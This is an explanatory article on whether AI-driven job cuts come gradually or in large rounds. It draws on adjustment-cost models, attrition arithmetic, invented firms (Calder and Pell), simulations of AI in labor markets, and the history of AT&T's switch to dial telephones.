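# How firm life-cycle phases shape the pace of workforce automation by AI

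## Phases of a firm and ways of shedding work

Workforce automation is the use of machines or software to do work that employers would otherwise pay people to do. With artificial intelligence (AI), this is mostly office work, such as answering customers, drafting documents, writing code and checking forms. How quickly AI removes or creates jobs, and in what pattern, is a separate question from how many. A company can try out AI for years while its staffing barely changes. It may then shed jobs slowly, by hiring less and leaving vacancies open, or in a few large rounds, once managers move from testing AI to using it to save money.

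The pace matters to the people affected. According to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, a change that takes three years could put many people out of work at once, while the same change over 20 years leaves them and their governments time to adapt.

In the experimentation phase, a firm tests AI in pilots and lets individuals use it, without redesigning jobs around it. In the later cost-optimization phase, its main aim is to produce the same output while spending less, including on staff.

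### Three clocks

Calling a company "early" or "mature" can refer to its growth, its use of AI or the state of the economy around it, and each of these changes at its own pace.

Victoria Dickinson, an accounting professor, developed a way to identify a company's life-cycle stage from its statement of cash flows, which records whether cash came in or went out through operations, investment and financing. *Trading Stages in the Company Life Cycle* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2023) applied an adjusted version of her method to US listed companies from 1990 to 2022. A company in the introduction stage loses cash on its operations and raises outside money to invest. A growing company earns cash from its operations but still raises more. A mature company pays for its own investment and returns cash to lenders and shareholders. A declining company loses cash on operations and sells assets. Most of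 the remaining companies fall into a "shake-out" stage.

Age is a poor guide to a company's stage. The median company in decline had been on the stock market for 10.1 years, compared with 13.8 years for the median mature company. Companies can also return to an earlier stage, as 25% of mature companies were in the growth stage three years later.

A surplus post is a filled job whose work the firm could now do without, given the AI available to it. A growing firm can move the holder to other work and hire one person fewer, but a firm with flat sales lacks this option. *Who Creates Jobs?* (Belsie, 2011) summarizes research on US firms from 1992 to 2005, which found that young firms of all sizes drove job growth, but firms more than ten years old with more than 500 workers employed about 45% of private-sector staff.

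The pace of automation also depends on the stage a firm has reached with AI. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) followed more than 20 large companies between 2023 and 2025 and found three stages. Companies first experimented widely. One insurer collected over 300 proposed uses in 2023 and put around 30 into operation. After about a year, finance chiefs wanted to see a return, a stage the study calls "the revenge of the CFO". Companies then scaled up some uses and shelved others.

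In that second stage, firms tightened spending on their AI projects. This differs from the cost-optimization phase because a finance chief who asks whether a tool earns back its licence fee has not yet asked how many clerks the firm needs. According to most surveys, many firms have not got beyond pilots.

The third clock is the business cycle, which affects how readily people quit. *Labor market flows in the cross section and over time* (Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger, 2011) traced hires, quits and layoffs at individual US workplaces. Quits dropped when the economy was weak, especially at workplaces that were already shrinking. An employer that wants to shed a given number of workers therefore has to lay off more people in a recession. The US economy was not in a recession in late 2026. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reported steady hiring and layoff rates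 for October and an openings rate of 4.6%, up from a low of 4% in December 2025, with finance and professional services in the lead.

Calder, an invented distributor of medical supplies, shows how the clocks can give different readings. It is forty years old, has flat sales and employs 2,000 people, 400 of them on an order desk that answers customers and sorts out mistakes. By the first clock Calder is mature, and one would expect it to look for savings. By the second it is a beginner, with staff using chatbots as they please and one pilot running. By the third, times are good, and 40 people leave the order desk every year for other jobs. Calder's rival Pell, also invented, is three years old and growing fast, yet it has always watched its wage bill closely. It is also much further along with AI than Calder, because it built its order handling around AI from the start.

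Suppose AI makes 60 of Calder's 400 order-desk posts surplus. In good times, the company could cut them in eighteen months by not replacing people who leave. If a recession halves the number of leavers, the same reduction takes three years even though the AI is identical, and the company starts to find layoffs tempting.

### Why automating a task does not remove a job

A test of the software can show that AI is able to do certain tasks, but not that sixty posts are surplus. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) separates what comes after into four stages, any of which can stall: a task's exposure to AI, the firm's adoption of the technology, the reassignment of the task and a change in employment.

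If AI takes over 15% of the work of each of the 400 people on Calder's order desk, it does the equivalent of 60 full-time jobs, but no single job disappears. Each person instead has six free hours in a forty-hour week. Those hours become 60 surplus posts only when the remaining work is divided among 340 people. Managers can do this through a restructuring, a planned reorganization of work and posts that usually happens all at once. It can also happen gradually, as people leave and their colleagues divide up their customers. Much of the dispute about the pace of automation is about which of these is more common.

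Firms may also want to use the freed hours for other work. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Gans describes a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents. She may spend the time on strategy and serve clients better, and if her price falls, she may attract more of them. But if there is no more legal work to be had, the firm needs fewer lawyers. Gans also warns that pay and employment can move in opposite directions. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the harder work that remains may pay better but employ fewer people.

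Some jobs are easier to split into separate tasks than others. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, model a job made up of two tasks. If the firm can separate them cheaply, AI takes one and the job narrows, which reduces employment when lower costs do not raise demand for the product much. If separating them is expensive, AI helps with one task and the worker stays. A job can also disappear while some of its work still needs a person, as when an order desk has only an hour of unusual cases a day, too little to justify a position. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes how AI may absorb so much of the recurring work that the remainder makes more sense as occasional review by a specialist.

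There is also reason to expect jumps in automation even if AI improves smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps, such as a data scientist framing a question, fetching data, building an analysis, drafting a report and presenting it. In the model, AI can do several neighbouring steps as a chain, and a person checks only the last output. Checking takes the same effort however long the chain is, so the only downside of adding a step is a higher risk that the whole chain fails.

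The risk of failure in a chain of AI steps falls quickly as AI improves. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently, a three-step chain succeeds 73% of the time; at 98% per step, the chain succeeds 94% of the time. Small improvements may change nothing until a longer chain becomes the cheapest arrangement, and then several steps move to AI together. In the model, the firm takes its jobs as given in the short run and redraws them only in the long run.

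Demirer and colleagues found real workflows in which AI does neighbouring steps together more often than chance would produce, which fits the model. But this result is about who does which step, and staffing could still change slowly after a sudden shift in tasks. Using a related model, Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that smooth technical change mostly shifts the contents of jobs smoothly, but that work is reorganized abruptly when the number of distinct jobs changes or when machines have standardized interfaces that let a firm split a job cleanly.

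### How staffing falls

Davis and colleagues start their 2011 analysis from a piece of bookkeeping:

employment now = employment last period + hires − layoffs − quits

If quits include retirements, the last term is attrition, meaning staff leaving voluntarily or retiring. Layoffs and attrition together make up separations, which are all endings of employment, whatever the reason. Every reduction in staff has to come from a change in one of these terms.

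The least visible route is to hire fewer people. Calder's new home-delivery arm hires 20 people when it might have hired 50. Staffing still rises, nobody loses a job, and the 30 missing posts appear in no record. If a firm does not replace people who leave, staffing falls, but only as fast as they leave. Redeployment partly hides the loss. If Calder moves 30 people from the order desk to home delivery, the order desk shrinks while the firm stays the same size, but those 30 fill posts that would otherwise have gone to outsiders, so the loss falls on people looking for work.

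Layoffs reduce staff quickly but carry an adjustment cost, which is what a firm pays or loses by changing its staffing, such as severance pay, disruption and lost know-how. In the simplest model that Davis and colleagues discuss, an employer who wants to shrink more slowly than people quit replaces only some of the leavers, while one who wants to shrink faster stops hiring and lays off the difference. In practice, people also abandon a struggling employer, and some of them need replacing. The main pattern still holds in the data, with both quits and layoffs rising as workplaces shrink and layoffs dominating where the shrinking is rapid.

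Finally, a firm can lose work to a competitor. Suppose Pell needs a quarter as many staff per order as Calder, cuts its prices and takes a third of Calder's customers. Calder then lays people off because of AI it never bought. Armstrong and Shah acknowledge that their evidence could miss this effect, because the companies they studied were mostly established leaders and drastic change might come from new competitors that organize work differently. They note the same problem with industrial robots, where firms that adopted robots added jobs on average, while firms without them may have declined.

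Ordinary turnover is large enough that firms can shed a lot of work without layoffs. Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026) reports official US figures of 5.4 million hires and 5.2 million separations that month. If employers had hired just 4% fewer people, the net gain in jobs would have disappeared without any extra layoffs. There are signs that firms do shed work this way. According to SIEPR, human resources executives see the effects of AI more in merged roles and forgone hiring than in layoffs, and CBS News' *AI job cuts are rising* reports weaker hiring of juniors alongside the publicized cuts at companies such as Meta and Intuit.

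### Gradual and discrete, level by level

The terms "gradual" and "discrete" are useful only when it is clear what is changing. Events that are sudden for a department can fail to show up in national statistics.

| Level | Gradual | Discrete |
|---|---|---|
| Department | Staffing falls no faster than people leave or transfer | A large share of posts goes at one time, faster than attrition allows |
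| Firm | Total staffing drifts down over years, and no single quarter accounts for much of the fall | Lumpy adjustment: long spells of little change, broken by large cuts |
| Economy | Losses build up a little each month | Several years' worth of losses falls within a few months |

If Calder closes its order desk in March and hires as many people for home delivery, the order desk loses all its jobs at once but the firm's total headcount stays the same. If it instead reorganizes one small department every year, each department loses jobs suddenly while the firm's total headcount falls gradually.

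How abruptly total employment falls depends on synchronization, meaning how many firms cut staff at the same time because of a shared trigger. Suppose 1,200 firms of equal size each cut a tenth of their staff once in ten years. If ten firms do so every month, total employment falls smoothly by about 1% a year, even though each firm's cut is abrupt. If half of the firms cut within the same six months, total employment falls by 5% in that time.

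Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2006), in *The Flow Approach to Labor Markets*, found that more than two thirds of US job destruction took place at workplaces that shrank by over 10% within the quarter, and more than a fifth at workplaces that shut down. These figures cover job losses from every cause and predate modern AI, so they cannot establish whether AI-related losses will follow the same pattern. But they do show that a steady national total of job losses is not evidence that individual employers cut jobs steadily.

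The reverse combination is possible too. If all employers cut hiring by a tenth in the same month, no firm would shrink faster than its workers left, but at October's hiring rate there would be 540,000 fewer hires that month. Fewer people would then quit because there would be fewer jobs to move to, which would soften the fall in employment, but the change would still feel sudden to a graduate looking for a first job.

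### The two rival claims

The gradual claim is that firms adopt AI one task at a time and take years to reorganize work around it. The labor that becomes surplus in any one year is small compared with normal turnover, so managers can save money by not replacing people who leave, without paying for layoffs. Growing demand absorbs part of the remaining surplus. Armstrong and Shah saw no significant layoffs linked to AI at the companies they followed, which had used AI for particular tasks and kept people in charge of the output. This is useful evidence about the first three years, drawn mainly from interviews with managers at large incumbents, but Armstrong and Shah add that it is no evidence about the next three.

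Defenders of the discrete claim can accept that all of this describes the experimentation phase. They would say that the people who leave through attrition are rarely the ones whose work AI now does, and that the large savings require redesigned jobs, which a firm cannot introduce piecemeal. Coy argues in *May Your Job Be Messy* that rebuilding an organization around a new technology means changing tasks, job boundaries, pay and reporting lines all at once. On this view, surplus posts accumulate unnoticed until a firm does that, and then a budget squeeze or a new chief executive leads it to cut them together.

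Fortune (2025) already predicted this shift, citing 48,000 job cuts at UPS, 14,000 at Amazon and 15,000 planned at Verizon, and a World Economic Forum survey in which 41% of companies expected AI to shrink their workforces within five years. However, the cuts had several stated causes, and the reductions expected over five years could come from either fast or slow automation.

Flat staffing in firms that are still running pilots favours neither claim, because both predict it. Firms that have deployed AI at scale and then set out to save money provide better evidence. If their staffing falls no faster than attrition, with hiring down and layoffs unchanged, that supports the gradual claim. If their staffing stays level for years and then drops by 10% in one quarter, while similar firms without AI show no such drop, that supports the discrete claim. The support is stronger if the drop follows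 a budget decision rather than an improvement in the software. Cuts for which the employer names AI as a reason are weaker evidence, because the employer may have had other reasons. For the discrete claim to hold across the whole economy, the cuts must also cluster in time.

Many firms will probably do both, slowing their hiring for two years and then restructuring. For these firms, the useful measure is the share of the total reduction that fell in the quarters of the restructuring.

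## Models of when a firm cuts staff

Firms may delay cutting a post they know is surplus, even though keeping it costs money. Economists explain the delay mostly by adjustment costs, which are the costs of changing staff levels. Whether staffing falls in steps or gradually depends heavily on how those costs vary with the size of the cut.

### A fixed cost for every restructuring

Suppose each restructuring costs a firm the same amount, F, however many posts it removes. F covers planning, legal advice, new software and the work lost while staff worry about their jobs. AI makes g more posts surplus each year, and each one costs c a year in pay and overheads until the firm removes it. For simplicity, ignore interest and assume for now that nobody leaves voluntarily.

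If the firm restructures every T years, the number of surplus posts climbs steadily from zero to gT and then drops back to zero. On average the firm carries gT/2 of them, so its cost per year is

F/T + cgT/2

Waiting longer lowers the first term, because the firm restructures less often. It raises the second, because surplus staff stay on the payroll for longer. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to T is zero:

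−F/T² + cg/2 = 0, which gives T = √(2F/cg)

The size of each cut is g times this interval, or √(2Fg/c). Shopkeepers can use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock.

If F = $5 million, c = $100,000 and g = 20, the best interval between restructurings is √5 years, or about 2.2, and each round removes about 45 posts. The firm then spends about $4.5 million a year, half on restructuring and half on surplus staff. Restructuring every year or every five years would raise the total to $6 million a year.

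If AI improves faster, so that 80 posts become surplus each year, the firm cuts about 89 posts every 1.1 years. Quadrupling the pace of automation doubles both the size and the frequency of the cuts, so faster progress in AI does not make the decline in staff smoother. Lowering F, the cost of a restructuring, would. If F were only $50,000, the original firm would remove four or five posts about every twelve weeks, and its headcount would appear to fall steadily in annual figures.

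A firm also loses little by cutting staff later than the best date. If the firm in the first example waits an extra year, its average yearly cost rises by only 7%. A manager can therefore wait for a convenient occasion, such as a merger or a bad quarter, which makes it easier for firms to cut staff at the same time.

Real managers do not know g in advance. *The Aggregate Effects of Labor Market Frictions* (Elsby, Michaels and Ratner, 2017) sets out a more general rule. A firm compares its staffing with the number it would choose if changing staff cost nothing. It makes no change while the gap is small, then moves all the way to the desired number once the gap passes a threshold. This is called lumpy adjustment. In the first example, the threshold is about 45 surplus posts.

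Models of this kind explain why so many workplaces leave their staffing unchanged for long spells, but they are worse at explaining how workplaces respond to a shock that hits all of them. Elsby and colleagues used US workplace records from 1992 to 2014 to test a family of models with fixed costs, costs per worker and the cost of searching for staff. Workplaces changed size slowly after a shock, whereas a pent-up need to adjust makes them change size quickly in the models. A summary measure of these movements swung about 50% more around recessions in the model than in reality. The economists speculate that this may be because managers need time to decide whether a change will last. A manager who doubts that an AI tool will keep working has the same reason to wait, even with more than 45 surplus posts.

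### Costs that grow with the cut

Some adjustment costs depend on how many people leave. The table shows what a firm would pay to cut 45 posts in one round or in nine, under three forms of adjustment cost. The figures are invented and exclude the wages of surplus staff kept on until later rounds.

| Form of the adjustment cost | One round of 45 | Nine rounds of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: $5 million per round | $5 million | $45 million |
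| Proportional: $50,000 per post | $2.25 million | $2.25 million |
| Faster than proportional: $2,500 × (posts in the round)² | $5.1 million | $0.6 million |

Total severance pay is roughly proportional to the number of workers cut, so it gives the firm no reason to bunch its cuts or to spread them out. It can still discourage the firm from cutting a worker it might need again.

Cost favors gradual cuts only if it rises faster than the number of posts cut. The cost of lost know-how probably does. If five people leave Calder's order desk, their colleagues can cover for them, but if 45 leave in a week, there may be nobody left who knows which hospital takes deliveries at the back entrance. *Organizational Capital and Employment Fluctuations* (van Rens, 2004) explains that a firm with costs of this kind can make small changes almost for free, but large ones quickly become very expensive, so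 it adjusts slowly and continuously.

Most firms face both kinds of cost. If the firm in the first example pays both the fixed $5 million and the rising cost in the last row, its best plan is still to cut staff in steps, but smaller ones, of about 32 posts every 1.6 years.

Lumpy adjustment may also become more common as firms move from adding AI tools to redesigning jobs, because redesign has higher fixed costs. Giving clerks a chatbot has little fixed cost, but rebuilding an order desk around AI requires new software, job descriptions and reporting lines, most of which cost about the same whether the firm cuts ten posts or fifty.

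### What attrition can absorb

A firm of 1,000 people with 10% yearly attrition loses 100 people a year. If AI makes 20 jobs unnecessary each year, the firm can replace 80 of the people who leave and lay off nobody. It could absorb the loss of 80 jobs a year in the same way, so the rounds of 89 layoffs in the earlier example would never happen.

This works only if people leave the jobs that AI affects, or if the firm can move staff between jobs. Suppose all 20 surplus posts a year arise in one department of 100 people. With the same attrition rate, only ten people leave it in the first year. The firm can avoid layoffs if

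surplus posts per year ≤ attrition rate × staff in the affected jobs + transfers out per year

Here the left side is 20 and the attrition term is 10, so the firm has to find ten transfers a year. If it finds none, the department's surplus of staff grows by more each year, because fewer people leave as the staff shrinks. After one year it has 90 people and needs 80. After two it has 81 and needs 60, and after three it has 73 and needs 40.

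The fixed-cost rule then applies to the excess staff who remain after attrition. If restructuring this department also costs $5 million, the firm does best to wait about three years and then lay off a little over 30 people. Attrition delays the layoffs and makes them smaller but does not prevent them.

A one-time surplus is different because the firm can wait for attrition to remove it. If the department has 20 surplus posts and ten people leave each year, the surplus lasts about two years and averages ten posts, so waiting costs about $2 million, less than a $5 million restructuring. With 40 surplus posts, waiting takes about four years and costs about $8 million, so restructuring is cheaper. Because doubling the surplus quadruples the cost of waiting, a sudden improvement in AI is more likely to cause layoffs than the same improvement spread over several years.

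All of this assumes that the firm can shrink when someone leaves. If colleagues can informally divide up a leaver's customers, attrition reduces headcount gradually. But if the firm must install new software and redesign everyone's job before the work can be shared out, it has to replace the leaver or run short-staffed until it has paid F, the cost of those changes.

### Putting off the reorganization

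A large part of the cost of restructuring may be managers' attention, which is worth more when business is good, so the cost can vary from year to year. Koenders and Rogerson (2005), in *Organizational dynamics over the business cycle*, built a model on this idea to explain jobless recoveries, in which output recovers well before employment does.

In one model, a firm starts small and may grow. Growth brings waste, such as duplicated effort and unnecessary tasks, because nobody yet knows the best way to run the larger organization. The waste adds a fixed number of workers, φ, to the payroll without adding output. Each period, the manager chooses between supporting production and reorganizing. While the manager reorganizes, production needs more labor per unit of output, and the reorganization succeeds only with some probability. If it succeeds, the firm needs φ fewer workers in every later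 period.

The cost of a distracted manager grows with the amount the firm is trying to produce, whereas the saving of φ workers is the same at any level of demand. The firm therefore goes ahead with the reorganization if demand is below a cutoff level and otherwise postpones it.

The model is not about AI, but surplus posts resemble the waste it describes. In the earlier example, suppose F is $5 million in good times and $3 million in a slump, when managers have less to lose from being distracted. If each state of demand lasted, the firm would restructure at 45 surplus posts in good times and at about 35 in a slump. A firm with 40 surplus posts would therefore wait through the boom and cut when demand fell, even if the technology had not changed.

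A firm in the model picks up its waste once, when it grows, but AI can keep making more posts surplus. In a long enough boom, the firm would eventually pass the higher threshold too, so it could restructure without a recession.

A discrete decision to reorganize can also produce a slow decline in total employment. In one illustration, Koenders and Rogerson gave each attempt a 5% chance of success per period, so the average reorganization took 20 periods. Each firm shed its extra workers all at once, but firms did so at different times, so total employment kept falling for a long while. When reorganizations always succeeded immediately, employment fell steeply in the first period and then rose. If AI projects often fail or run late, that alone would make the decline in total employment more gradual.

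One good objection to the model, which Koenders and Rogerson raise themselves, is that if wages are higher in booms, removing a post saves more then, which weakens the reason to wait. Another comes from the economist Fernando Alvarez, who noted in a commentary printed alongside their paper that hiring varies more over the business cycle than firing does, although most of the movement in the model comes from firing. Koenders and Rogerson answered that a firm that expects to need its experienced workers again may keep them and shrink through attrition, which would show up as steady separations and very low hiring. Postponed reorganization can therefore lead to a hiring freeze as easily as to layoffs.

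Van Rens reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about slack periods. In his model, workers spend part of their time on organizational tasks such as maintenance, bookkeeping and training, which do not raise current output but reduce later output if neglected. When business picks up, the firm first moves workers from these tasks to production and hires only when the neglect begins to reduce output. When business is slow, it can use the spare labor to catch up on these tasks instead of cutting staff.

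Hours freed by AI could disappear in the same way. Calder's clerks might spend them correcting ten years of bad customer records, which is useful but finite work. Once the backlog is gone, those hours are worth much less, and jobs that seemed necessary turn out to be surplus. Because the backlog causes the delay, managers could foresee the cut even if they did nothing to hurry it.

Berger (2012), in *Countercyclical Restructuring and Jobless Recoveries*, supports the view that firms restructure in bad times. In his model, firms grow "fat" in booms, lay off their least productive workers in recessions, and can then meet rising demand without hiring. The model produces a four-quarter jobless recovery after the 2007–2009 recession. It also accounts for 55% of the decline in how closely labor productivity follows the business cycle.

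Berger argues that this behavior became more common because unions lost power in the 1980s, which made firing cheaper and gave firms more freedom to choose whom to fire (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More on countercyclical restructuring and ZMP*, 2011). The change in productivity was larger in the states and industries where union coverage fell most, which Berger calls suggestive evidence.

This is consistent with the fixed-cost formula, in which a lower F leads to smaller cuts, once attrition is taken into account. In the department with 40 surplus posts, waiting for attrition costs about $8 million. If restructuring costs $10 million, the firm waits and its staffing falls gradually. If it costs $5 million, the firm lays off all 40 workers at once. If it costs almost nothing, the firm cuts posts as they become surplus and never accumulates 40. Making layoffs cheaper can therefore replace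 a gradual decline with a single large cut, and making them cheaper still can make the decline gradual again.

### Do phases predict cuts?

In these models, the number of surplus posts, the cost of removing them and the level of demand determine when a firm cuts staff. The models don't need an experimentation phase or a cost-optimization phase. Management researchers have more often described organizations in terms of changing aims.

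James March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished exploration, which includes searching and experimenting, from exploitation, the refinement and use of what an organization already knows. The two compete for money and attention. Exploitation brings returns sooner and more reliably, so organizations that learn from their results tend to shift towards it, which sometimes harms them in the long run.

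Testing AI in pilots is a form of exploration, and using it to cut spending is a form of exploitation, so March's argument gives a reason to expect firms to move from the first to the second. It does not predict when they will, and exploitation does not have to mean fewer staff. Calder could refine its AI tools to answer customers faster with the same 400 people. March's simulations also suggest that a firm that shrinks through a hiring freeze may learn less. Moderate turnover improved what the simulated organization knew, because newcomers had not yet absorbed its established beliefs.

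*A Dynamic Model of Process and Product Innovation* (Utterback and Abernathy, 1975) describes how innovation shifts as a manufacturer's product matures. At first, a firm changes its product often and makes it with flexible methods. As the product changes less, firms compete more on price, and innovation shifts to the production process, including automation. If AI follows this pattern, large labor savings will arrive once a service has become standardized. Calder's order desk fits the pattern, but Pell does not, because it automated its process before it had a settled business.

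A firm's phase can predict staff cuts only if an analyst can identify the phase before the cuts, from other evidence. If an analyst decides that a firm has entered its cost-optimization phase because it has just laid off 500 people, the claim that firms in that phase lay off staff is true by definition. Utterback and Abernathy acknowledged a related problem. They found statistical support for their sequence in existing records of innovations from five industries, but adapting those records had made some of their measures depend on one another.

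The cash-flow stages that Mauboussin and Callahan used avoid the circularity, because an analyst can assign them without knowing about layoffs. But a mature firm with 70 surplus posts and one with none fall into the same stage. Koenders and Rogerson's model does better on this point. It links slow job growth in a recovery to the length of the expansion before it, which anyone can measure in advance, although they could check the model against only eight US recessions.

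The idea of phases is more useful if a change in the firm's aim changes a number in the fixed-cost model. Suppose managers in the experimentation phase believe that the person in a surplus post does $75,000 worth of other useful work a year. Keeping the post then costs a net $25,000 a year, and with F and g as before, the firm would not restructure until it had 89 surplus posts. After three and a half years, it has 70. A new finance chief then decides that the other work is not worth paying for. The annual cost of a surplus post returns to $100,000, the threshold falls to 45, and the firm cuts all 70 posts although its software has not changed.

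This version makes two testable predictions. Cuts should follow budget decisions, and among firms with similar attrition and similar AI, those that experimented longest should make the largest first cuts. If the size of the first cut is unrelated to the length of the experiment, surplus posts were probably not accumulating, and "cost-optimization phase" is just a name for the period in which a firm happened to lay people off.

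### Mixed firms and AI-only rivals

Competition can produce sudden job losses even without any fixed cost. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model an economy in which people and copies of an AI sort themselves into competing firms. The number of people is limited, but firms can run as many copies as they are willing to pay for. Each worker, human or AI, has some skill at particular tasks and some ability to coordinate with others. Better task skills raise a firm's output per worker at any size, while better coordination lets the firm grow larger before meetings and misunderstandings cancel out the gains from growth.

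The result depends on how well people and AI combine. The best output per worker a firm could achieve varies with its share of humans, from none to all. If a graph of this relationship bulges upwards (is concave), a mixture does better than the average of the two extremes, which can happen when people and AI are good at different tasks. Firms then employ both, and as AI improves, the most profitable share of humans falls without a jump.

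If the curve sags (if it is convex), mixing does worse than the average of the extremes. This can happen when one kind of worker is better at both the tasks and the coordination, so that adding more of that kind brings gains that reinforce each other. Firms are then either all human or all AI, and what matters is which kind produces more cheaply. In the simplest case, with a single type of human worker and AI firms already operating, everyone has a job as long as

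AI-only output per copy ÷ cost per copy < human-only output per worker ÷ lowest acceptable wage

When the inequality reverses, nobody does. Human wages can fall for a while to keep human firms competitive, but not below what people could get outside these firms.

Imas and colleagues illustrate both outcomes with a small economy of coders, writers and coordinators. In the first case, the AI's coordination stays just below that of the human coordinators while its task skills rise from 3 to 3.4. A mixed firm smoothly reduces its coders and writers from 4.58 to zero (the model allows fractions of a person). In the second case, the AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination improves from 0.80 to 1.04. The twelve coders and writers keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when AI-only firms become cheaper, the human-only firms disappear and all twelve jobs are lost at once.

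"Gradual" here means gradual as AI ability rises, not necessarily over time. In the first case, the last coder or writer goes when the AI's task skills reach about 3.30, only 10% above their starting level. If a single new release delivered that 10%, all of those cuts could happen at once. In the second case, a real AI-only firm would need time to win customers and wait for contracts to expire. The model omits adjustment costs and attrition. It describes the staffing that competition would lead to at each level of AI ability, and the costs discussed earlier determine how fast firms reach that staffing.

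As AI gets better at coordinating, the curve can also go from bulging to sagging, and unemployment would then rise gradually before it spiked. A smooth decline in employment in the early years would not rule out a later jump in unemployment.

Imas and colleagues think this change has not happened yet. They cite estimates that doubling the number of AI agents working together raises their output by only roughly 40 to 60%, though they add that this probably understates the value of AI teams because it ignores how much faster they finish. For now, they expect existing firms mostly to adjust their mix of people and AI. They see the sharpest disruption so far on online freelance platforms, where people work alone and have no colleagues whose skills make up for their weaknesses. They also stress that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

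If AI improves inside Calder's own order desk, the company can choose between attrition and restructuring. But its adjustment costs will do little to protect those jobs if Pell takes most of its customers.

New work may eventually replace the work lost at such firms, but employment could dip in the meantime. In the model in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), automation would displace no hours of work overall if output of existing products could expand as soon as they became cheaper to make. If expansion takes time, hours fall at first, then recover as established firms grow again and new products appear.

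### Lost hiring and dismissals

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) separates layoffs from jobs that firms never fill, using a simulated labor market with 300 people and 25 firms. AI systems apply for jobs alongside the people, and hiring one represents buying any software that fills a position. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant and open more positions when expansion looks profitable.

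A firm dismisses someone if an adequate AI is available and

(human wage − cost of the AI) × 12 periods > firing cost

In the main case, the AI costs 70% of the human wage. If that wage is 1, replacing a person saves 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, more than the firing cost of 2. When the AI costs 90% of the wage, the saving is 1.2, which is less than the firing cost, so firms dismiss nobody.

To measure the effect of each route, Fofanah ran the market with and without AI, then raised the firing cost to 8, which stopped all dismissals. In the main case, AI left 12.2 fewer people in work on average. Without dismissals, the loss was still 5.0, all of it from openings that AI filled instead of people. Dismissals therefore accounted for the other 7.2. Firms dismissed about 22 people per run, and 94% of them found work again at some point, but their job searches added to the competition for openings, many of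 which went to AI.

AI reduced human employment more when it was more expensive. When AI cost as much as a person, 27.7 fewer people had jobs, even though firms dismissed nobody and chose the human whenever the two cost the same. Firms expanded to 312 positions with cheap AI but only to 277 at equal cost. AI still filled many of the openings because it applied every period, lost nothing in screening and had no minimum wage demand. Cutting its applications from five per period to one barely changed the result.

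How strongly customers responded to lower prices mattered even more. With AI priced at 70% of the human wage, 21.6 people lost their jobs when customers responded weakly, compared with 0.8 when they responded very strongly, a loss too small to distinguish from zero. A firm that can sell much more at a lower price has enough work for both its new AI and its existing staff.

Fofanah describes the parameters as stylized, and the effect sizes should not be applied to a real economy. Wages in the model never adjust. Each AI fills a whole position, so firms never have to divide up partly automated jobs. Firms pay a firing cost for each person but no fixed cost per round of layoffs, so they have no reason to save up surplus posts and cut them together. Unemployment still jumps by 8.3 percentage points in the first period when AI arrives, and about half of that increase later fades. Much of the jump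 is built into the simulation, because AI becomes available to every firm on the same date.

The split between the two routes still shows that counting only dismissals can mislead. That count would be about 22 per run when AI is cheap and zero when AI costs as much as a person, although the loss of human employment is more than twice as large in the second case.

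## Earlier automation inside individual employers

Employers automated work long before generative AI, and some left records detailed enough to test the models. The best evidence comes from cases where researchers know when an employer automated and can compare its workers with similar people elsewhere.

### A changeover that took minutes

In 1920, telephone operators connected most local calls in the United States by plugging wires into a switchboard. Operators, most of them young women, made up about half the workforce of AT&T, the dominant telephone company and by the early 1920s the country's largest employer. Dial telephones let callers connect local calls themselves. Turning the dial sent electrical pulses to a machine at the telephone exchange, which completed the circuit.

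The changeover from switchboards to machines, known as a cutover, took a few minutes, but preparing for it took two to three years. The local telephone company had to get approval from regulators, install the machines, give customers dial telephones and print new directories.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) dates these cutovers using AT&T records and thousands of newspaper articles, and combines the dates with US censuses from 1910 to 1940. It focuses on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because cities of this size typically changed over all at once. By 1940, 261 of them had changed over. The paper compares these with cities that still had manual switchboards, adjusting for population because larger cities automated earlier.

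After a cutover, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. The census took place only every ten years, but cities changed over in different years, so some were counted soon after a cutover, and those counts show that the drop was immediate. The remaining operators handled long-distance calls, inquiries and emergencies, which required more experience.

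Operators also left their jobs often, at a rate of up to 40% a year according to AT&T memos. At that rate, only 36 of every 100 would remain after two years, and 22 after three. Normal departures during the preparation could therefore have covered much of the cut, but the switchboards needed a full crew until the cutover. In a companion paper, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), Feigenbaum and Gross explain that exchanges needed transitional workers for the final months, whose jobs would end with the cutover. Although the posts were cut in one step, the number of long-serving operators who lost their jobs was probably much smaller than the number of posts cut.

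### Operators and the women who came after them

Feigenbaum and Gross followed about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. Most women changed their names when they married, so the researchers linked their records using family trees that genealogists had compiled. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhood, then compared these differences between cities with and without a cutover.

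In cities that kept their switchboards, roughly a quarter of operators still had the same job ten years later. A cutover lowered that share by 8 percentage points, or about a third. It also made operators over 25 about 7 points less likely to be working at all, while the effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain. Among operators of all ages who were still working, a cutover made a move to a lower-paying occupation about 10 points more likely.

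These figures miss some of the harm, because a woman who spent two years out of work and then found an equally good job would appear unaffected at the next census. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities covered by a 1933 US government report, 51 had jobs a year later, including 18 with the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in between and then earned less than before.

The cutovers also removed a common first job for women who had not yet started work. About 2% of the young, white, American-born women working in these cities were operators. Turnover was high, so Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the change may have closed off an entry-level job for 10% to 15% of the most affected age groups.

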